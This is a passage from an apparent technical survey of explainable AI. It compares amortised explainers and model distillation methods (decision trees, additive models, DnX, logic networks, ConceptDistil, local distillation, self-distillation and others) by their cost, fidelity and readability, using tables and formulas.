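The break-even point of 20 prompts is low, but the calculation assumes that both methods' explanations are equally good, and LIME's were better on every measure in the table above. It also leaves out the computing needed to train the two networks and any queries for the optional stage. The break-even point rises to 1,250 prompts if the explainer is instead compared with removing each of 15 sentences in turn, which takes 16 runs. With Llama's word probabilities available, that method had a slightly larger gap than the explainer on the first measure (0.123 against 0.108).

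Schinagl and colleagues count time. Training AHA took about four and a half hours, or 16,200 seconds, and they divide this by the seconds saved per image. But the training used four graphics processors, while they timed the explanations on one. The last column below counts the time of all four:

| Rival | Seconds saved per image | Published break-even | Counting all four processors |
|---|---|---|---|
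| MDA | 13.63 | 1,190 images | 4,750 images |
| TIS | 1.15 | 14,070 images | 56,300 images |
| ViT-CX | 0.84 | 19,190 images | 76,800 images |

The processors differed, so the last column is only a rough guide. With three refinement steps per image, which AHA needed to beat TIS on insertion, the published break-even points rise to 26,130 images against TIS and 51,760 against ViT-CX. Halving the number of perturbations in training lowers them again, with a small loss of quality. AHA never breaks even against LeGrad, which takes less time per image and needs no training.

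The number of images FastSHAP must explain before it saves more time than its training took also depends on the method it is compared with. Compared with KernelSHAP, it takes about 1,530 images from CIFAR-10, or about 135 from Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Compared with Grad-CAM, it takes around two million CIFAR-10 images.

These counts exclude failed training attempts and the accurate explanations that a developer needs to measure the explainer's error. Falling back on sampling for some cases also raises the break-even point. If a fifth of the cases need it, the average saving per explanation falls by a fifth, and the lender needs 25% more explanations to break even.

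### When the model changes

An explainer is trained to explain one version of one model. After training, most of the explainers described here use only the input and sometimes the output, without accessing the model itself. If the lender updates its network and the new version starts to rely on an applicant's postcode, the old explainer will still attribute refusals to missed payments.

Schinagl and colleagues created this situation by retraining an image classifier with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. The new classifier recognised sunglasses with a circle 100% of the time. The explainer for the original classifier still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, but after a few steps of further training against the new classifier, it highlighted the circle instead.

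Refinement can therefore postpone retraining, but it needs the new model's gradients and makes each explanation much slower. At three steps, AHA takes 0.547 seconds per image instead of 0.016. Schinagl and colleagues also applied explainers trained for one transformer classifier to another, and the quality fell less than MDA's did in the same test. They used only images that the classifiers got right, where two models are most likely to rely on the same evidence.

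If the lender has to retrain the explainer after every update, it spends *F* each time, and the number of explanations between updates has to exceed the break-even point. By the published count, someone who explains 2,000 images between updates would save time with AHA compared with MDA, but would lose time compared with TIS or ViT-CX. The company that runs a closed language model may also change it without telling customers, who can detect this only by sending the model new queries from time to time and comparing the answers with the explainer's scores.

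## Distilling the black box into an interpretable model

An amortised explainer needs little computation for each explanation, but it leaves the lender with two networks that nobody can interpret. If the lender instead distils its network into a small decision tree, staff can explain any refusal by following one branch. The network takes 200 seconds to label 100,000 past applications for training the tree, and after that each explanation takes almost no computation.

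The student's training data are also easy to get. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, point out that the teacher only has to label a training set, so the method needs neither repeated probing nor access to the teacher's internals. True labels aren't necessary either, which helps a lender because nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The network can still estimate a probability for each of them, and the student can learn from these estimates.

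Staff can also examine the whole student before anyone relies on it, and measure its fidelity and accuracy on new applications. If it is accurate enough, the lender can let it make the decisions, and the branch that leads to a refusal is then the actual reason for it. As long as the network makes the decisions, though, the explanation is only as reliable as the student's imitation of the network, and a model simple enough to read may not imitate the network well.

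### What trees and additive models can express

Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996. A tree explains each applicant's prediction with the short list of conditions she met on the way to a leaf. But a tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight leaves, so it can output at most eight different probabilities.

Decision trees are especially inefficient at representing effects that simply add up. Suppose the network adds together the effects of four features, each with four levels. There are 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and a tree that gives each one its own output needs 256 leaves. Each explanation then lists eight conditions, and the tree is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton distilled a network into a "soft" decision tree, in which each question weighs all the features together and sends a case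 left or right with some probability. A soft tree can express more with the same number of leaves, but its questions are harder to read.

An additive model handles the same example with 16 numbers, one for each level of each feature. Tan and colleagues use students of this form:

$$\hat F(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

Each $h_i$ is a curve, which they call a feature shape, giving feature *i*'s contribution at every value it can take. They fit the curves by minimising the squared difference between the student's output and the network's logit, using either smooth splines or averages of many small trees. A curve shows whether the risk rises steadily with debt or jumps at some threshold. For a single applicant, the attribution is one point on each curve.

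Tan and colleagues tested whether the student's curves show what a network has learned. They sorted measurements such as breathing rate into a few bins, then trained a network on the binned values to predict deaths from pneumonia. They trained the student only on the unbinned measurements and the network's outputs, yet its curves had steps at the edges of the bins.

What an additive model can't express is an interaction between features. The lender's network gave these outputs for an applicant with average income. Suppose that the four cases are equally common, and that the student is fitted to probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple:

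| Features kept from her application | Network | Best additive student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Debt | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Missed payments | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Debt and missed payments | 0.66 | 0.63 |

In the network, her debt adds 0.06 without the missed payments and 0.18 with them. The student can give debt only one effect, so it uses the average, 0.12, and is wrong by 0.03 in every row. This changes the decision in the third row, where the applicant has the same missed payments but average debt. The lender refuses anyone above 0.5, so it would approve this applicant using the network but refuse her using the student.

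Tan and colleagues compared their students with other ways of building a curve for each feature, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units as teachers. On risk scores from an online lending company, the spline student typically differed from the network's output by 1.71 points, while curves built from Shapley values differed by 4.83. On bicycle rentals, the student typically differed from the network by 0.92, almost as much as it differed from the true figures (0.98). Interactions between features are a likely reason for the gap between student and network. Adding terms for pairs or triples of features improves accuracy, but the reader then no longer gets one curve per feature.

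Trees and additive models can also be combined. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) describes trees in which each leaf contains a small linear model instead of a single value. The splits can then capture the interactions, while the linear models capture the remaining effects. In the lending example, one split on missed payments is enough for the student to reproduce all four outputs exactly, with a debt effect of 0.06 in one leaf and 0.18 in the other.

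Finding good splits takes more work than in an ordinary tree. One algorithm, SLIM, considers every threshold of every feature and fits a linear model on each side. Three others first use a statistical test to choose the feature, then search for a threshold within that feature only. Herbinger and colleagues measure fidelity by how much of the variation in the black box's outputs the student reproduces:

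$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the black box's output for case *i*, $s_i$ is the student's, and $\bar y$ is the average of the black box's outputs. The number of leaves serves as a measure of how hard the tree is to read.

They also measure stability, because small changes in the training data can give a tree quite different splits. For two trees with the same number of leaves, they count the pairs of cases that both trees put in the same leaf or both trees separate. If the trees are unstable, a lender that refits its student every month could give similar applicants different reasons, even if the network and the student's fidelity stayed the same.

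### A linear student for graph neural networks

Speed was the main aim of Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*. They explain graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things, such as user accounts that trade Bitcoin with one another. Each account is a node with features of its own, and each layer of the network combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours. In a common design, layer ℓ computes

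$$H^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(\tilde A\, H^{(\ell-1)}\, W^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $H^{(0)}$ is the table of node features *X*, *Ã* is a scaled table of which nodes are linked, *W* holds the fitted weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. After three layers, the prediction for an account can depend on every account within three links of it. An explanation should identify the ones that mattered.

GNNExplainer, an early method, does this by giving each link an adjustable weight and searching for the weights that preserve as much information as possible about the original prediction. Each step runs the network forwards and then backwards to find how each weight should change, so steps are slower for deeper networks. The search also starts again for each node. PGExplainer avoids the repeated search by training an amortised explainer, but it needs access to the network's hidden layers. PGMExplainer needs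 only inputs and outputs, but on a laptop it could take up to an hour to explain one prediction on Pubmed, a network of scientific papers.

Pereira and colleagues replace the network with a student that has no σ. Multiplying by one layer's weights after another is then the same as multiplying once by a single matrix Θ:

$$\hat Y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\tilde A^{L} X\, \Theta\big)$$

Training fits Θ so that the student's class probabilities match the network's on all nodes. This requires only the network's outputs, and gradients pass only through the student, both during training and afterwards.

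Because the student is linear, its logits for node *i* are a sum of separate contributions, one from each node *j*, plus a constant:

$$Z_i = b + \sum_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \tilde A^{L}_{ij}\, X_j\, \Theta$$

The basic version of the method, DnX, looks for the weights $e_j$ that solve

$$\min_{e}\ \Big\| \sum_j e_j c_j - \sum_j c_j \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } e_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j e_j = 1$$

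Without the condition that the weights add up to 1, every node would get a weight of 1, which explains nothing. The problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The problem's difficulty depends on the student, not on the original network.

The faster version, FastDnX, skips the search and gives each node the score $c_j \cdot (Z_i - b)$, which is high if the node pushes the output in its final direction. Suppose a student with a single output gets contributions of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3 from three neighbours, for a total of 1.5. FastDnX scores them 1.8, 0.9 and −0.45. DnX puts all its weight on the first neighbour, because no weighted average of the three can get closer to 1.5 than 1.2. With several classes, the contributions point in different directions, and DnX may divide the weight among several nodes.

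Distilling a three-layer network took between 2.7 and 32.4 seconds on a laptop. After that, FastDnX was up to 65,000 times faster than GNNExplainer. On the two Bitcoin networks, it was more than 40,000 times faster than PGMExplainer, even with a share of the distillation time added to each explanation. Spread over 500 accounts, the slowest distillation adds 0.065 seconds to each explanation, but someone explaining a single account has to wait the full 32 seconds.

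To measure the quality of the explanations, Pereira and colleagues used artificial graphs with small patterns, such as houses or grids, attached to a larger base. The correct explanation for a node in a pattern is the rest of that pattern. The table gives the share of correct nodes that each method found, in percent. The last column is for a test that Pereira and colleagues added, which ranks nodes by the entries of $\tilde A^3$ and uses no trained model at all:

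| Graph | Student agrees with network | FastDnX | Best earlier method | Links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 94.2 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| BA-Community | 86.6 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 98.1 |
| BA-Grids | 99.9 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 99.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 87.3 | 94.1 | 95.9 |
| Tree-Grids | 98.0 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| BA-Bottle | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 99.9 |

FastDnX beat the earlier methods on four of the six graphs. But the ranking by links beat every method on all six, although it uses no information about the network being explained. A high score in this test is therefore poor evidence that an explanation describes the network. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks may be too simple.

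The first column also has a weakness. The student trained on the network's outputs for all nodes, so the agreement seems to include the nodes it learned from. On BA-Community, the student had its lowest agreement, 86.6%, but still found most of the right nodes. This is because the test measures only whether the student can tell the patterns from the base, which it could do even though it confused the classes within the patterns.

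The Bitcoin networks are a harder test, because experts marked the correct explanations. On Bitcoin-Alpha, among accounts within three links, 95.8% of DnX's top three were correct, compared with 89.8% for FastDnX and 81.5% for the best earlier method. Another test measures how much accuracy the original model loses when its input is only the part of the graph that the explanation selects. At the middle of three explanation sizes on Bitcoin-Alpha, the loss was 0.004 for FastDnX, 0.012 for DnX and 0.148 for GNNExplainer. At one of the other sizes, GNNExplainer had the smallest loss, 0.008.

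Pereira and colleagues also prove a bound on how unfaithful to the network an explanation taken from the student can be. It equals the corresponding bound for the student plus 2α, where α is the largest gap between the two models' outputs. However, the proof needs that gap to be small on altered graphs too, including those in which the explanation has changed some nodes' weights. Distillation compares the models only on the original graph, so close agreement there doesn't guarantee a small α.

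The method suits predictions about single nodes, for which linear graph models are often about as accurate as nonlinear ones. Linear models are much less accurate than nonlinear ones for predictions about whole graphs, and Pereira and colleagues don't expect the method to work well for these without a stronger student model.

### Students with more capacity

A differentiable logic network can express more than a short decision tree, and people can still trace how it reaches a prediction. It turns the features into yes-or-no conditions, joins these in pairs with operators such as AND and OR, and counts the votes for each class. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* describes a network that classified a patient as having liver disease by eight votes to seven, using four of the twelve available features. The conditions behind the eight votes were an alkaline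 phosphatase level above 40.62 and low values of two other enzymes. Because the margin was only one vote, a doctor would also want to see the conditions behind the other seven, which the diagram of the network also shows.

These networks are hard to train because the error signal weakens as it passes back through the layers. A teacher's probabilities should give a stronger signal than plain labels. The paper tests this on 20 datasets, with an ordinary neural network as the teacher and four ways of applying distillation. Averaging its results over the datasets gives these accuracies, with every class counting equally:

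| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 85.5% |
| Logic network trained on labels only | 76.9% |
| Distilled, fixed design, 25 distillation settings tried | 77.9% |
| Distilled, design and settings searched together | 77.1% |
| Distilled only while learning the connections | 76.9% |
| Distilled only while learning the operators | 76.4% |

The largest gain was more than 15 percentage points, on the liver disease dataset, which accounts for most of the one-point average gain in the third row. Picking the variant that did best on each test set would raise the average to 79.9%, but a user can't know in advance which one that will be. Distillation therefore closes only a small part of the gap between student and teacher. The gap also varies a lot between datasets, from 94.9% for the best student and 95.9% for its teacher on credit card fraud to 75.5% and 97.0% on letter recognition.

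The students take very little computation to run. For predicting which customers will leave a bank, the most accurate student uses about 2,800 basic logic operations per prediction, while its teacher uses 7.67 million. Training them can take hours. On a set of census records, searching for a good design and training it took about 13 hours. With a teacher's help, a large design chosen arbitrarily reached nearly the same accuracy in about three hours (82.60% against 82.64%). The teacher scored 85.50%.

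A list of yes-or-no conditions is less practical for text. *Xai-driven knowledge distillation of large language models for efficient deployment* (2024) introduces DiXtill, which produces a student that outputs a score for each word along with its classification. The teacher is FinBERT, a 110-million-parameter language model for financial text, and the task is to label tweets as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the market. The student is a small recurrent network that processes the words in sequence, with an attention layer that weights each word.

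DiXtill adds a third term to the usual distillation loss. It compares the student's word scores $\sigma^S$ with attributions $\sigma^T$ computed on the teacher by integrated gradients:

$$L_{\text{XAI}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^T \cdot \sigma^S}{\|\sigma^T\|\,\|\sigma^S\|}\right)$$

The term is 0 if the two sets of scores are proportional and 1 if they are exactly opposed. These are the results on 2,486 test tweets:

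| Model | Accuracy | Size | Speed relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 85.5% | 439 MB | 1 |
| FinBERT with less precise numbers | 85.2% | 182.5 MB | 1.5 |
| DiXtill student | 84.3% | 3.45 MB | 8.7 |
| Same student, ordinary distillation | 82.7% | | |
| Same student, no teacher | 80.2% | | |

The student is 127 times smaller than the teacher and 1.2 points less accurate, but training it requires the teacher's attributions for all 9,938 training tweets. If the only aim is to avoid running integrated gradients on FinBERT, the student saves computation only after about 10,000 explanations, not counting the computation needed to train it.

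The student's word scores are also less of an explanation than a branch of a decision tree, because the recurrent layers mix each word with its neighbours, in a way nobody can read, before the attention layer weighs it. Since training pushes the scores towards the teacher's attributions, they are partly a prediction of those attributions, like the output of an amortised explainer. A further difficulty is that a negative score in the teacher's attributions means that a word counts against the chosen class, while in the student's attention layer it means only that the word gets little weight.

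The paper reports that DiXtill's word scores agree better with the teacher's attributions than the scores of students trained by ordinary distillation. Here the extra task of explaining coincided with higher accuracy, but in other cases it makes the student worse at imitating the teacher.

### When one student must both imitate and explain

Feature scores may mean little to someone who reviews suspicious payments all day. Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, therefore explain a fraud detector in terms of concepts, meaning patterns that fraud analysts recognise. The student first estimates the probability $\hat y_i$ that each concept is present in a payment. It then reproduces the detector's score as a weighted average of these probabilities:

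$$\hat y_{\text{score}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \hat y_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ vary between payments. An analyst sees which concepts are present and how much each contributed to the score. The original detector stays in use, and its accuracy does not change.

Training balances two errors, λ times the error in imitating the detector plus 1 − λ times the error in recognising concepts. Human analysts labelled a small sample of payments with concepts, and models trained on that sample labelled the rest. Bento and colleagues then compared the student with one that only imitates and one that only recognises concepts. They used 107,000 test payments from an online retailer, chosen because the existing fraud system was unsure about them. Fidelity here is one minus the average difference between the student's score and the detector's:

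| Student | Fidelity to boosted trees | Fidelity to neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates only | 93.31% | 98.44% |
| Imitates and explains, trained together | 91.43% | 97.10% |
| Learns concepts first, then imitates | 88.07% | 94.73% |

For the neural network, the average error almost doubles, from 0.016 to 0.029. Students also recognise concepts less accurately when they have to imitate the black box. On a standard measure where 50% is chance, the student that only recognises concepts scores 78.1%, and the one that also imitates the boosted trees scores 76.4%. Learning the concepts first helps preserve that score but lowers fidelity.

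Part of the loss probably comes from the form of the explanation. The student's output is a weighted average of concept probabilities, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. If the detector scores a payment 0.9 because of something the analysts have no concept for, and no concept has a probability above 0.4, the student can't output more than 0.4. During joint training, the student can raise a concept's probability to get closer to 0.9. That improves fidelity but makes the explanation less accurate, because the analyst now sees a concept that isn't there.

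### Fitting a new student for every prediction

A linear model that fails over the whole range of cases may still work well near one of them. LIME relies on this, and Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) use it to make predictions as well in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*. For each new case *x\**, they fit a linear student to the true outcomes of past cases, guided by a black box φ. They fit it with the lasso, which the original LIME uses to pick a few features.

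The teacher helps in two ways. It first decides which past cases are relevant. Case *j* gets a weight that falls as its predicted outcome moves away from that of the new case:

$$S_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\big(\phi(x_j)-\phi(x^*)\big)^2}{\sigma_\phi^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_\phi^2$ is the variance of the teacher's predictions. The teacher's prediction for the new case then enters the fit as if it were one more observation:

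$$\min_\beta\ \frac12\sum_j S_j\,(y_j - x_j^\top\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{m}}\big(\phi(x^*) - x^{*\top}\beta\big)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

Here *m* is the effective number of past cases after weighting, and μ is the ratio of an ordinary lasso's error to the teacher's. The teacher therefore has more influence when it is more accurate or when the case has few neighbours. If the teacher is no better than the ordinary lasso, the method uses the lasso.

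Craig and colleagues demonstrate this on the fuel economy of cars. The teacher is TabPFN, a large network pretrained to make predictions from tables. With μ = 2.03 and a typical *m* of 141, the teacher's prediction counts about as much as 24 average cars. The squared prediction errors on the test cars were:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| One lasso for all cars | 10.81 |
| Local distillation | 5.59 |
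| TabPFN | 5.25 |

For one mid-range car, the student predicted 23.7 miles per gallon, and the true figure was 23.9. Weight had by far the largest coefficient, followed by model year. The coefficients differ between cars. For example, the number of cylinders helps predict fuel economy for the least efficient cars but not for the most efficient. The single lasso does not use cylinders at all.

The car result is typical. On 17 datasets, the students recovered a median of 94% of TabPFN's advantage over the lasso. But the students aren't always readable. In a study of breast cancer patients with 17,322 gene measurements, the median student used 94 genes. Craig and colleagues checked which of these were dependable by repeating the fit 100 times with random noise added. Typically, only 15 genes appeared in more than 90% of the repeats.

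A student's coefficients describe cases that count as neighbours because the teacher predicts similar outcomes for them, not because their features are similar. Suppose the teacher predicts a 0.6 risk of default for two applicants, one because of debt and the other because of missed payments. Each applicant strongly influences the other's model, so the coefficients may not describe either of them well.

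The method also brings back extra computation for every prediction. In the formula $C = n \cdot c + f$, *n* falls from 1,000 runs of the black box to one, but *f* is now a new lasso fit on the past cases. For 50,000 applications, the lender needs 50,000 runs of the teacher and 50,000 fits, or about five million fits if it repeats each one 100 times to check its stability. The fits are independent, so they can run in parallel, and each is quick when there are few features. For a slow teacher, this is still far less computation than LIME needs. But the lender can no longer examine the student before using it, because each applicant gets a different one.

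## Self-distillation: making a lighter, interpretable version of the same network

A decision tree distilled from the lender's network learns only from the network's outputs. It has to find useful patterns in the applications, even though the network's layers already detect many of them. In self-distillation, the student reuses some of those layers or trains alongside them, so it has less to learn.

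### Networks that teach themselves

In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues trained a network, then trained a second one of the same design on the first one's outputs. They called the second a born-again network, and it often predicted better than the first. But it is no smaller, so a perturbation method needs as much computation to explain one of its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues put the teacher and its students inside one network in 2019. They added small classifiers, called exits, after some of the earlier layers and trained each exit *i* to match both the true label and the output of the deepest layer:

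$$L_i = (1-\alpha)\,H(y, q_i) + \alpha\,H(q_{\text{deep}}, q_i) + \lambda\,\|F_i - F_{\text{deep}}\|^2$$

Here *q* is the predicted probabilities and *F* the internal features, so the last term also pulls the exit's features towards those of the deepest layer. After training, a user can cut the network off at an exit. If the lender's network had ten layers that took equal time and an exit after the third, one evaluation would take 0.6 milliseconds instead of 2, and an explanation with 1,000 evaluations would take 0.6 seconds instead of 2.

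Training an exit takes little computation because the layers below it already exist. Sharing layers should also keep the student closer to its teacher. If the third layer gives two applicants identical features, neither the exit nor the rest of the network can tell them apart. But the exit may still use information that the later layers ignore. For example, if the third layer carries information about both missed payments and overdrafts, the exit could rely on overdrafts while the full network relies on missed payments.

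Keeping the original network's depth also seems to help. *TIP* (2017) describes an experiment in which simpler image classifiers performed worse after distillation than after ordinary training on the labels. The paper suggests that distillation works best when the student is as deep as the teacher and has only somewhat thinner layers.

A network cut off at its third layer is still a black box. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* points out that compression makes a black box smaller or faster but no easier to interpret. To be interpretable, the student must also have a form people can follow. Several researchers have built such students from a network's own parts, though most don't call it self-distillation.

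### Training the student alongside its teacher

Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2021), in *DISK-CSV*, train a text classifier and its student at the same time, and call this concurrent knowledge distillation. The teacher turns each word into a vector of 128 numbers, processes these vectors in further layers, and ends with a single vector *h* for the whole text. The student shares the word vectors and adds one new vector $v_k$ for each class. Training minimises

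$$L = L_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda_1\big(1-\cos(\bar x, \tanh v_{\hat y})\big) + \lambda_2\big(1-\cos(h, \tanh v_{\hat y})\big) - \lambda_3 D$$

The first term is the teacher's ordinary classification error. The second pulls the vector of the class that the teacher predicts, $\hat y$, towards $\bar x$, the average of the text's word vectors. The third pulls the same class vector towards the teacher's summary of the text. *D* grows with the distances between the class vectors, so subtracting it keeps them apart.

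After training, the student no longer needs the teacher's other layers. It averages the word vectors of a new text and picks the class whose vector points in the most similar direction. To explain the choice, it gives each word $x_i$ the score $\cos(x_i, v)$, where *v* is the vector of the chosen class. These scores come close to an exact account of the prediction, because for a text of *l* words

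$$\cos(\bar x, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \frac{\|x_i\|}{l\,\|\bar x\|}\,\cos(x_i, v)$$

The published scores leave out only the fraction, so a word with a long vector affects the result more than its score suggests. Multiplying each score by the fraction would make the explanation exact.

The same formula limits what the student can represent. An average ignores word order, and "not" contributes the same vector in any phrase. Yet Babiker and colleagues report a similarity to the positive class of 0.76 for "good" and −0.15 for "not good", but −0.61 for "sucks" and 0.69 for "not sucks". If averaging "not" with "good" gives a negative similarity, "not" must have a negative similarity itself, so averaging it with "sucks", which is also negative, can't give a positive one. The published scores therefore can't all come from one set of vectors averaged as the paper describes.

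Babiker and colleagues tested six kinds of teacher on four datasets, and the student was more accurate than the separately trained network every time. One dataset contains nurses' notes from calls to a Canadian health line, which the model uses to predict whether each caller should go to hospital or can stay at home. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, was right for 66.5% of calls, and its student was right for 72.2%.

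The students' consistent lead over their teachers may come more from weak teachers than from distillation. Babiker and colleagues didn't tune the networks or start from pretrained word vectors, and they used at most 50 words of each film review. They also didn't report results for the same student trained on labels alone, which would separate the teacher's contribution from that of the simple design. Some of the students were also poor copies of their teachers. On a set of encyclopedia entries, one teacher scored 69.0% and its student 90.4%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the entries.

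The student is faster than the transformer but not much smaller. On the nurses' notes it has 2,966,528 parameters and the transformer has 3,049,602. Nearly all the parameters in both are word vectors (23,174 words with 128 numbers each). Skipping the remaining layers cuts the time for a prediction from 0.085 seconds to 0.007. Computing the word scores takes only one extra comparison per word.

Babiker and colleagues also compared these scores with scores from LIME, which used about 5,000 samples per explanation. Deleting the highest-scoring words changed the predictions more when the scores came from the student. But both methods were explaining the student, and the paper doesn't report how long LIME took.

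### Letting the network choose the groups

A lender could use one linear formula for applicants with a poor payment history and another for everyone else. Seo and Li, in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* (2024), train a student of this kind, a mixture of linear models:

$$\hat y = \sum_{j=1}^{J} v_j(x)\,\big(a_j + b_j\cdot x\big), \qquad v(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Vx + c)$$

The weights $v_j(x)$ describe how strongly a case belongs to each group and also come from a linear model. For classification, each group's linear output passes through a softmax before the averaging. To understand a prediction, one looks up the case's group and reads that group's coefficients.

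Fitting such a model is difficult because nobody knows the right groups in advance, so Seo and Li get them from a deep network. They sort the outputs of each hidden layer into a few clusters and treat each combination of clusters as a candidate group. For a set of flower photographs, five clusters in each of two layers gave 25 combinations. Adjustable gates then merged these into four groups, one containing mostly yellow flowers and another mostly white.

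Training takes two stages. The deep network, the gates and a first set of linear models learn together from the true labels. Seo and Li then train the student to predict the labels and reproduce the network's groups:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[L(\hat y_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(w_i\,\|\,v_i)\Big]$$

KL measures the mismatch between the network's group weights *w* and the student's weights *v*. In what Seo and Li call co-supervision, the student learns how the network divides up the cases instead of learning its predictions. For handwritten digits, the student also uses the network's first layer of image filters.

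The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Data | Logistic regression | Model that uses the deep network's groups | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Flower photographs | | 0.927 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | | 0.859 | 0.775 |
| Survival with melanoma | 0.739 | 0.720 | 0.761 |
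| Parkinson's disease from voice | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.778 |

Seo and Li see little average difference between the two versions, but the student does much worse on CIFAR-10, where they had trouble finding simple features that work. On the two medical datasets, whose inputs are named measurements, it has no statistically significant advantage over a single logistic regression (p = 0.34 and 0.43). The clearest gains are on photographs, where the coefficients apply to the outputs of image filters, which mean less to a reader than blood pressure or debt.

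The student model can also be long. For Parkinson's disease, it has only two groups, but the larger group's formula uses 391 voice measurements, and identifying that group takes 384 measurements. Seo and Li compare reading the model to reading one logistic regression. The comparison is fair as to the model's form, but few people could follow hundreds of coefficients.

The paper gives training times but not explanation times. One training pass through the flower photographs took 34.3 seconds in the first stage and 16.1 in the second, compared with 6.0 for a small ordinary image network.

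### Reducing a trained network to a few linear formulas

A trained network can also supply linear formulas. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, uses the fact that such a network is an ordinary linear model for all cases that switch on the same neurons.

Take an invented network with two neurons, where *d* is an applicant's debt in months of income and *m* is her number of missed payments:

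$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 0.2\max(0,\, d-6) + 0.9\max(0,\, m-1)$$

An applicant with a debt of ten months' income and three missed payments switches on both neurons. For every applicant who switches on both, the network reduces to −4.1 + 0.2*d* + 0.9*m*. This gives her log-odds of 0.6, a 65% probability of default. Each further missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds, which we can read from the formula without any perturbations.

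Knauth trained a network with three layers of ten neurons on home loans from the US bank Wells Fargo, using 55 features to predict default. Its 30 neurons have more than a billion possible on-off patterns, but only 202 occurred in practice, each with its own formula. Since 202 formulas are still far too many to read, he simplified the network in two steps.

The first step, flattening, builds a new network with a single hidden layer. Each formula $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ from the old network becomes one neuron in the new one, unless it ignores the input altogether:

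$$u_k = \max(0,\; w_k\cdot x + b_k), \qquad p = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k u_k\Big)$$

σ is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a probability. Only the β coefficients need fitting, and an ordinary logistic regression on the true labels does this. The second step removes the neuron with the smallest coefficient, refits the regression, and repeats. A neuron with a small coefficient separates two regions with almost the same formula, so merging them changes little.

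The last column of the table is a count of the multiplications in one run, worked out from the size of each network:

| Network | Accuracy | AUC | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 neurons in three layers | 75.3% | 0.847 | 760 |
| Flattened, 201 neurons | 76.6% | 0.846 | 11,256 |
| Pruned to 17 neurons | 76.8% | 0.846 | 952 |
| Pruned to 3 neurons | 76.0% | 0.843 | 168 |
| Pruned to 2 neurons | 75.9% | 0.843 | 112 |

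The two-neuron network uses only two formulas in practice and predicts almost as well as the original. A person could check a lending model like this in full. Flattening is less reliable for small networks. When Knauth used it on networks that sort handwritten digits into odd and even, those with only two neurons dropped from 89.1% to 87.8% accuracy on average, while those with five layers of 20 neurons rose from 97.5% to 97.8%.

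Knauth expects faster computation but doesn't time it. By the count above, the most accurate version needs more multiplications than the original, and only more heavily pruned versions need fewer. Explaining a single prediction doesn't become much faster either, because one run of the original network already identifies the active formula. The student's advantage is that one formula covers most borrowers in the two-neuron network, whereas a formula from the original may hold only for a narrow range of applicants.

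The other formula shows a weakness. It covers borrowers with high credit scores, good payment records and small loans relative to the value of their homes, and the network predicts that none of them will default. But within this group, a higher credit score raises the predicted risk. The formula's starting value is low enough that it still predicts no default for any of them, so the odd coefficient doesn't reduce accuracy. A borrower who read the formula as an explanation would still conclude that her good credit counted against her.

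The final regression is fit to true labels rather than the original network's outputs, so the method is closer to rebuilding a network than to distilling it. Knauth compares the two networks' accuracy but doesn't measure how often they agree on the same borrower.

### Comparing new cases with typical ones

For photographs, even a short linear formula over pixels explains little. An image network's predictions can instead be explained with similar pictures. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) introduces KMEx, which keeps a trained network's encoder (every layer except the final classifier). The encoder turns each training picture into a vector, often of about 500 numbers. K-means clustering then finds a few typical vectors, or prototypes, for each class. A new picture gets the class of the nearest prototype.

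The explanation for a photograph of a woodpecker is therefore that the encoder places it closest to a particular cluster of woodpeckers, and the user can look at the training pictures nearest to that cluster's prototype. The paper points out that this produces a new model, since the original network made its predictions without prototypes.

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, argue that many ordinary image networks already work in nearly this way. Their encoders produce a vector $h_r$ for each of *R* positions in the picture, average these, and compare the average with one vector $c_j$ per class. The order of the last two operations makes no difference:

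$$\Big(\frac1R\sum_{r} h_r\Big)\cdot c_j = \frac1R\sum_{r}\,(h_r\cdot c_j)$$

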